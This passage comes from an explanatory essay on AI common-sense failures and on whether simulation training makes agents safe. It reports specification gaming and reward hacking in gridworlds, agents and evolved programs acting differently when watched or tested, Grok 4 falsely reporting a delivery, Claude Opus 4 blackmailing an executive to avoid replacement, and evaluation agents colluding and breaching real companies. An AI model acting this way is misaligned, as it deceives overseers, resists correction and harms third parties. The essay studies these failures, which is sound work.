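| Work out which bag holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved, and ask where | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the customer has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
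| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Each task was attempted five times, so the individual percentages are rough, but the overall gap is clear. The models did worst on the social tasks. None of the six models tested detected in any attempt that the customer was missing. Grok 4 reported that it had delivered the butter and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anybody could have picked the butter up. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude Opus 4.1's 60% for route planning to luck, because the models kept directing the robot straight through walls, and after enough failed attempts it sometimes drifted round the corner.

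These models are all about a year old, and their successors have improved a great deal in other ways, so the scores don't measure how far robots' judgement lags behind people's today. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still finds that robots struggle in unstructured environments, but this finding covers movement as well as judgement.

### Why machines make these mistakes

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Seven months later, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash, GPT-5.2 recommended walking ten times out of ten. One reason for the difference is that a mathematics problem states every condition that matters, while the car-wash question includes an irrelevant distance and doesn't mention that the car has to be there to be washed.

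Lack of experience does not seem to fully explain these failures, though people who favour learning by acting would blame it. Anyone who has been to a car wash remembers being in the car, but some models answered correctly without that experience. Models that failed Wu and colleagues' questions had usually learned the missing fact. Extra training for robots did not help in Butter-Bench, where Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which had that training, averaged 27%, compared with 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

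Lack of experience better explains mistakes in perception and control. In Butter-Bench, models sent a robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. The models then avoided stairs, but one drove the robot up to a staircase to photograph it as a warning and went off the edge. Video models' poor results on IntPhys 2 also reflect mistakes in perception rather than advice.

Another explanation is that text leaves out the obvious, as Lenat said when he started Cyc. People often write that short trips are better on foot, but hardly anybody writes that you need to take the car with you to wash it. The results of Li and colleagues fit this explanation quite well. As they weakened the misleading detail across three versions of each question, accuracy rose from 70% to 84%. Stating the requirement helped most with the models that had been missing it. Models still seem to learn the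 fact, but because text so rarely states it, they may not use it often enough.

A third possibility is that the models answer too quickly. xAI's Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten when it reasoned before answering and never when it didn't. Wunderlich used each company's default settings, under which GPT-5 reasoned first and GPT-5.2 didn't. However, Kimi K2 Thinking also reasons first and was right only twice. In Li and colleagues' experiment, telling models to think step by step changed selectivity by 0.013 at most, although several of them probably reasoned without being told to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go through the wash but still chose walking. More reasoning seems to help only when the model uses it to check what the person wants to achieve.

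None of these explanations implies that the mistakes are permanent. A particular mistake can disappear with one new model, though similar mistakes become rarer more slowly. Claude Opus 4.5 got the car wash question wrong every time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, got it right every time. Later models could have memorised the answer to a famous question, but that cannot explain the correct answers from Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in 2025, before the question spread. The tyre question is nearly the same problem, however, and in July 2026 most of the models that Li and colleagues tested still had trouble with questions of this type.

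### Making the same mistakes as people

A machine can match people's scores and still be hard to predict, because it may fail at different things. We predict other people by assuming that they find easy what we find easy, which works because people tend to fail at the same things. If a new colleague can explain how an engine works, for example, we assume she knows that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there.

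Suppose a person and a machine each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. They might miss the same ten questions or ten different ones. Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure for this in 2020, called *error consistency*:

κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Here *o* is the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, and *e* is the share expected by chance, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Both have 90% accuracy whichever ten questions they miss, but κ is 1 if they miss the same ten (*o* = 1) and about −0.11 if they miss ten different ones (*o* = 0.8). Geirhos and colleagues found that image-recognition networks of the time made much the same mistakes as each other, but that these overlapped with people's mistakes little more than expected by chance.

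Nguyen and colleagues scored each of 4,407 claims by how widely people accept it and know that others do, then calculated the same score from each language model's probabilities of answering yes. The scores from two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. The models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43 at best, and those of GPT-4o, one of the more capable models in the study, at only 0.13.

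The car-wash results show a similar difference. GPT-5 was right in 70% of trials and people were right 71.5% of the time, but these figures measure different things. The human figure comes from asking 10,000 people once each. Most of those who realised that the car had to come along would presumably realise it again, so you could learn whose answers to rely on. GPT-5's figure comes from asking one model the same question repeatedly, so a correct answer doesn't mean it will be right the next time.

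People can learn a machine's odd weaknesses from experience, as Anthropic's staff did with the AI that ran their shop, but they may have to start again when the model changes. Under the default settings, someone who had learned that GPT-5 usually answers the car wash question correctly would have been wrong to expect the same of GPT-5.2.

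## Whether training in simulation makes behaviour safe and predictable

People can often work safely with a machine that makes strange mistakes if they know in advance what those mistakes are. Simulation seems a good way to find out. A simulated robot can spill boiling water on a simulated child, and the only consequence is a lower reward. Engineers can also repeat rare hazards. If a child runs out from behind a parked van once in every 100,000 kilometres of driving, a real car has to drive 100 million kilometres to encounter this a thousand times. A simulator can produce a thousand cases in an afternoon, each at a different speed and in different light. Developers can also test an agent before releasing it and hold back any version that does badly.

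How much simulated training improves safety and predictability depends on whether the agent has learned to avoid harm or only to score well, and on whether it behaves the same way outside the simulator.

### Setting a limit on harm

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try some bad actions. Designers usually discourage the dangerous ones by subtracting a penalty from the reward, but they have to guess how large the penalty should be. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates this problem using the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision.

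Suppose the car earns $10 a trip. If it drives recklessly, it completes 10 trips a day and has a collision every 10 days. If it drives carefully, it completes 8 trips a day and has a collision every 100 days. With a fine of $100 per collision, reckless driving earns $90 a day on average and careful driving $79, so the car learns to be reckless. With a fine of $300, the figures are $70 and $77, so it learns to be careful. The designer could not have known how large to make the fine without knowing how many trips the car would complete, and how often it would collide, in each style of driving.

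In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the designer chooses an acceptable number of collisions instead. Training looks for the policy π that

maximises *J*ᵣ(π), subject to *J*꜀(π) ≤ *d*,

where *J*ᵣ is the expected reward, *J*꜀ is the expected cost (here, the average number of collisions) and *d* is the limit. One common method treats the fine as adjustable. The training program raises it while the car has too many collisions and lowers it when the car is well below the limit.

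Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent seeks reward while keeping unsafe behaviour below a set limit, as the standard approach to safety during learning. They built Safety Gym to test it. In its 18 main environments, one of three simulated robots has to reach a place, press a button or push a box without running into obstacles. The layout changes at the start of every attempt, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route. Agents trained without a limit often ran into things in pursuit of reward. Adjusting the penalty for collisions during training kept them down better than constrained policy optimisation, a more elaborate method that Achiam had helped to invent.

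The limit applies only to an average. A car limited to 0.02 collisions a day could have none for 999 days and 20 on the thousandth. Ray and colleagues mention stricter versions, which limit the chance of a very high cost or the average cost of the worst outcomes.

Somebody also has to define the cost function, and critics object that this raises the same problem as writing a good reward. Ray and colleagues answer that prohibitions are more reusable than goals, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. That seems right as far as it goes, but a penalty for collisions alone doesn't teach a car to let an ambulance past.

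A policy that stays within its limit in the simulator may exceed it in reality, where brakes and floors behave differently. *SPiDR* (2025) describes a training method with formal guarantees for this case. Policies trained only in simulation stayed within their limits on two real robots. This result is encouraging for hazards that engineers can define and measure, such as getting too close to a wall.

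### Small worlds with a hidden score

An agent's reward cannot show whether the reward itself is slightly wrong, so researchers at DeepMind built a set of tests with two scores. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes eight safety problems, each on a board of at most 10 by 10 squares. The agent learns from a visible reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. The researchers tested two reinforcement learning algorithms that were recent at the time, and both earned high rewards but poor hidden scores in the following four worlds.

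| The world | What the designers wanted | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor, present half the time, punishes the use of a short cut | Always go the long way round | Take the short cut when the supervisor is away |
| A boat earns reward for crossing arrows on a circular track | Complete laps | Go back and forth over one arrow |
| The agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered | Water the tomatoes | Put on a bucket that makes every tomato look watered |
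| A box blocks the way to the goal | Push it only where the agent could move it back | Push it wherever is quickest |

In another world the reward was correct, but the test differed from training. The agents learned to cross a lava lake on a bridge, and the researchers then moved the bridge one square. Some agents walked straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

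In the first four tests, the agents never saw the score they failed on, which may seem unfair. Leike and colleagues reply that designers of real systems will also leave things out of the reward. They add that an agent has an incentive to get better at avoiding lava, since that earns it more reward, but no incentive to correct a faulty reward.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of these worlds. The models saw the board and the available moves but no description of the task. All four models tested took the short cut whether or not the supervisor was there. On the boat track, GPT-5-mini settled into stepping on and off one arrow, while a reasoning version of Qwen3 worked out that it should do laps. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the worlds with reinforcement learning, which widened the gap between the visible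 reward and the hidden score. The smaller models found a rewarding habit early and stopped exploring before they came across the safe one.

Some of these failures look more like confusion than gaming the reward. GPT-5-mini's habit on the boat track earned it less than half the visible reward Qwen3 got from doing laps. Confusion can also look like good behaviour. In a world with an off switch, Qwen3 got almost the best possible hidden score because it did not try to avoid being switched off, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square that switches it off for something to pick up. Anyone looking only at the score would have expected the model to accept being switched off elsewhere too.

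### Raising altruists in a sealed world

In 2022 Jake Cannell proposed a far more ambitious use of simulation, in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. He wants to develop AI that cares about others by raising agents in sealed simulated worlds, which he calls "simboxes":

1. Agents grow up in a simulated society, where they learn, cooperate and compete. They do not know that it is a simulation, and probably lack the concepts to suspect it.
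2. The designers arrange situations in which an agent's choice matters a great deal to others.
3. Panels of people judge how far the agent did what the others would have wanted. They can read its thoughts, but it never learns its score, so it cannot learn to please them.
4. Researchers keep the designs that do well, make them more capable and test them again.
5. In the final test, one agent gains power over its whole world. It can either bring back and empower all the others at the cost of its own life, or keep the power and lose them.

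Cannell argues that engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation, and that it would be very unwise to try out a powerful AI for the first time in the only real world we have. The second point is hard to dispute. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker, because US simulations draw on the results of more than a thousand real nuclear tests, and nobody has a comparable record for powerful AI.

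The plan also requires agents that know nothing about simulations. Today's most capable agents start from models trained on internet text, which includes many discussions of simulations and AI safety tests. Cannell plans to restrict what agents know, and developers could train them on carefully selected text instead, but the agents would then lack much of the knowledge that makes current agents useful.

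Keeping the score secret may not help as much as Cannell hopes, because selection can favour agents that pass a test even if no agent knows the test exists. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from Charles Ofria's work on small programs that copy themselves and mutate. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, Ofria tested each mutant separately and removed any that was faster than its parent. The copying rate stayed level for a while and then rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying themselves when they received them. When he made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones, the programs evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some still passed the test. In a simbox, repeatedly keeping the designs that judges like could likewise favour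 agents that merely appear altruistic. Reading the agents' thoughts should make this less likely, as long as those thoughts reliably predict what the agents will do.

Training in simulation may also be unethical. If agents as capable as people can also suffer, researchers would be putting whole societies of them through wars and deaths to select a few designs and discard the rest.

### Exploiting the simulator's mistakes

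*Specification gaming* means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend, as the boat does when it moves back and forth over one arrow. Simulated evolution has produced many examples. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that could jump, and first scored them by how high their centre of gravity got. Some evolved into tall towers that did not move. He then scored them by how far their lowest block rose from the ground, and got a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell over head first and swung its foot into the air.

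Other creatures took advantage of errors in the simulated physics, as OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents later did. Lehman and colleagues give these examples, among others:

- Some of Karl Sims's swimming creatures twitched small parts of their bodies very fast. The simulator's small calculation errors then added up and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds.
- A simulator of soft robots saved time by using longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Robots evolved to have very few cells, sank slightly into the ground between steps, and vibrated along as the program kept pushing them out.
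- Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would bring a landing aircraft to a smooth stop with a cable. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They used a force so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft or the pilot.

In the last example, the simulator gave its best score to a landing that would probably have killed the pilot.

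Lehman and colleagues picked 32 stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. They also consider exploits useful, since each one reveals a bug that engineers can fix. After Sims fixed his simulator, for example, his creatures evolved realistic ways to swim. But engineers notice an exploit when the result looks absurd or too good to be true, and a robot that gains a few per cent from a small error in the simulated friction just appears to have learned well.

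### The right skills with the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal, because that goal and the intended one led to the same behaviour in training. For example, a kitchen robot might get a reward for each dirty cup it washes in simulated kitchens where the sink holds only dirty cups. It may learn to wash whatever is in the sink, and the mistake would not show until the sink held something else, such as a phone in a real kitchen.

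In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

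The success rate alone would have hidden the problem. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that just kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in the way. The trained agent even got stuck jumping against the wall at the end of a level with the coin in view behind it.

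More varied training helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more reliably if just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

Training can also concentrate on the most informative levels. *Regret* is the difference between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most it could have got. An agent that always runs right has high regret in a level where the coin is somewhere else, so a program that picks levels with high regret will pick many like that. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a mouse has to find cheese that is nearly always in the corner of a maze. When only 1% of mazes had it elsewhere, all the regret-based methods taught the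 mouse to look for the cheese, but domain randomisation, which drew mazes at random, did not.

These remedies all require training to include at least a few cases where the two goals differ. Designers can add such cases for coins and cheese once they have thought of them. But a household robot could learn thousands of coincidences between intended and unintended goals, and its designers will not think of them all.

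Armstrong and colleagues' own method works without reward in the new levels. Their program uses pictures from levels with the coin in new places to propose two goals that would both explain the earlier rewards, and asks a person to choose one. The agent then practises in the new levels with the chosen goal. It got the coin in 71.70% of them. Asking a person is a sensible idea, but the method is proprietary and Armstrong's company developed it, so independent tests would be useful.

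### Surviving what nobody foresaw

Natural selection has had to deal with this problem for as long as there has been life. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that it deals with it much better than reinforcement learning does. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risks, to which one can assign a probability, from uncertainty, to which one cannot. The argument goes roughly as follows:

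1. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the agent will work in the same world it trained in.
2. Training therefore improves performance in the situations that designers anticipated, and gives an agent no credit for coping with any others. It can even make the agent more fragile, by teaching it to rely on nothing else ever happening.
3. Evolution keeps producing different kinds of organism, and each new kind creates new problems for the rest. Lineages that can't cope die out.
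4. Living things therefore descend from a very long line of survivors of events that nobody planned for, and many of them cope well with new ones.

Their example is the zebra mussel, which reached the North American Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. Although it had never lived there, it was soon blocking water pipes. By contrast, they think it would be very ambitious to expect a car trained only on American roads to drive in Britain without further training, although people do this on holiday.

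One reply is that we hear about the mussels because they succeeded. Most species that people carry to new places do not establish themselves there, and more than 99% of all species that have ever lived are extinct. Evolution produces a huge variety of designs, most of which fail, and a car company cannot develop cars that way on public roads.

A second reply is that broad enough training may produce the same robustness. Lehman and colleagues consider this optimistic. But Wayve, a British self-driving software company, said in 2025 that its system had adapted from British to American roads with about 500 hours of American driving data. The system still needed local data, but much less than it would have needed to train from scratch. People who drive abroad also start with years of general experience, so their success does not depend on evolution alone.

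An agent can also act sensibly in a situation it did not foresee. If it recognises that something is unfamiliar, it can slow down, stop or ask for help. Lehman and colleagues include failing gracefully in their definition of robustness, and it may be the most practical part of that definition. Designers still have to decide what counts as graceful, because a stop that is safe in a car park is dangerous on a level crossing.

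It would be hard to copy evolution's method inside a simulator, because only events that the simulator's rules allow can happen there. Agents can surprise one another, as they did in hide-and-seek, but they will never encounter a power cut or a burst pipe unless the rules allow for one. Developers could get part of the benefit by having one team build an agent while another keeps whole categories of event secret until the agent is finished.

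### What a million safe runs can prove

Some simple statistics show how much depends on what the simulator leaves out. Suppose an agent completes *n* simulated runs without a failure. If it fails at a rate of *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on *p*, with 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After a million runs without a failure, the failure rate is probably no more than 3 per million. This assumes the runs are independent and cover the simulator's whole range of situations, since a million near-copies of one run would be much weaker evidence.

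The result also applies only inside the simulator. Suppose that one real situation in 1,000 is of a kind that the simulator does not include, and that the agent fails in 10% of those. They alone produce a failure rate of

0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or 100 per million, more than 30 times the limit from the simulated runs. A billion simulated runs would reduce the 3 per million to 0.003 and leave the 100 unchanged. Halving the share of situations that the simulator misses would remove 50.

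Real trials would expose the problem much sooner. At 100 failures per million, an agent has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 real situations without failing. The figures of one in 1,000 and 10% are invented, and a developer can't find the true values by running the simulator, because it contains no record of what it leaves out.

But showing that failures are very rare also takes a lot of real-world testing. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. American road accidents then killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least that safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which is why developers want to use simulation as well.

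### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have the longest public record of any machines that developers have tested heavily in simulation and then released among ordinary people. In 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in The Next Web's *Snowmen can't walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* that a lack of common sense would probably be the main obstacle to using them widely. A human driver knows to expect pigeons, but not broken glass, to move out of the way. Self-driving cars at the time often braked hard for things that no person would stop for, and their most common accident was being hit from behind. Mitchell doubted that training in virtual environments would be a shortcut to common sense.

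The cars have since done better than this suggested. Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, said in 2020 that its software had driven 15 billion miles in simulation, compared with about 20 million on real roads. It now carries passengers without a driver in several American cities. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, published an analysis of 56.7 million driverless miles. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, though such crashes are so rare that the margin of error is wide. In February 2026 Waymo announced a learned simulator based on Genie 3, which can generate events its cars have hardly ever met, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

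Waymo's cars have sometimes failed to stop for school buses, as American drivers must when a bus is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had driven past its stopped buses 19 times since the start of the school year, including at least five times after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of the cars slowed down or stopped before driving past. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars by updating their software.

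More violations followed, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an inquiry in January 2026. According to its preliminary report on one case that month, the car had sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were on, and the worker had wrongly answered no. So at least one of the failures was partly due to a human mistake, which would not have appeared in a simulation of the car alone.

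School buses are familiar to every American driver and easy to simulate, so the unforeseen events that worry Lehman and colleagues cannot explain these failures. Developers can anticipate a hazard, prepare for it and still get it wrong. In this case, a school district with cameras on its buses discovered the problem. The overall safety figures may still be right, because a car can be much safer than people on average and still make a mistake that very few people would make.

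An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 was closer to an unforeseen event. Another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a rival company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the kerb, as it would after a minor crash, and dragged her about six metres. A human driver would have known that she was still under the car, even without seeing her. The infants and chicks in the experiments on hidden objects also expected things to still be there when out of sight.

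### Telling a test from the real thing

Tests are a poor guide to behaviour if an agent can recognise them. Leike and colleagues compare their absent supervisor environment with the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. Language models can often tell tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models both test conversations and real ones. Given one test and one real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

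A model can behave very differently when it concludes that it is being tested than when it concludes that the situation is real. In a June 2025 experiment, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic asked the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs in which it stated that it was in a test, and in 55.1% of those in which it stated that the situation was real. The runs may have differed in other ways, so the belief may not account for the whole difference. Even so, a developer whose tests were always recognisable as tests would have measured a blackmail rate close to 6.5%.

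The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, but this can be dangerous if the tests are connected to real systems. In July 2026, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that two of its Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and an unreleased internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. The incidents went back to April.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a larger case that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during another cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. This resembles the specification gaming in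 the simulated worlds, but unlike Feldt's aircraft, which could only break the simulator, these agents affected a real company.
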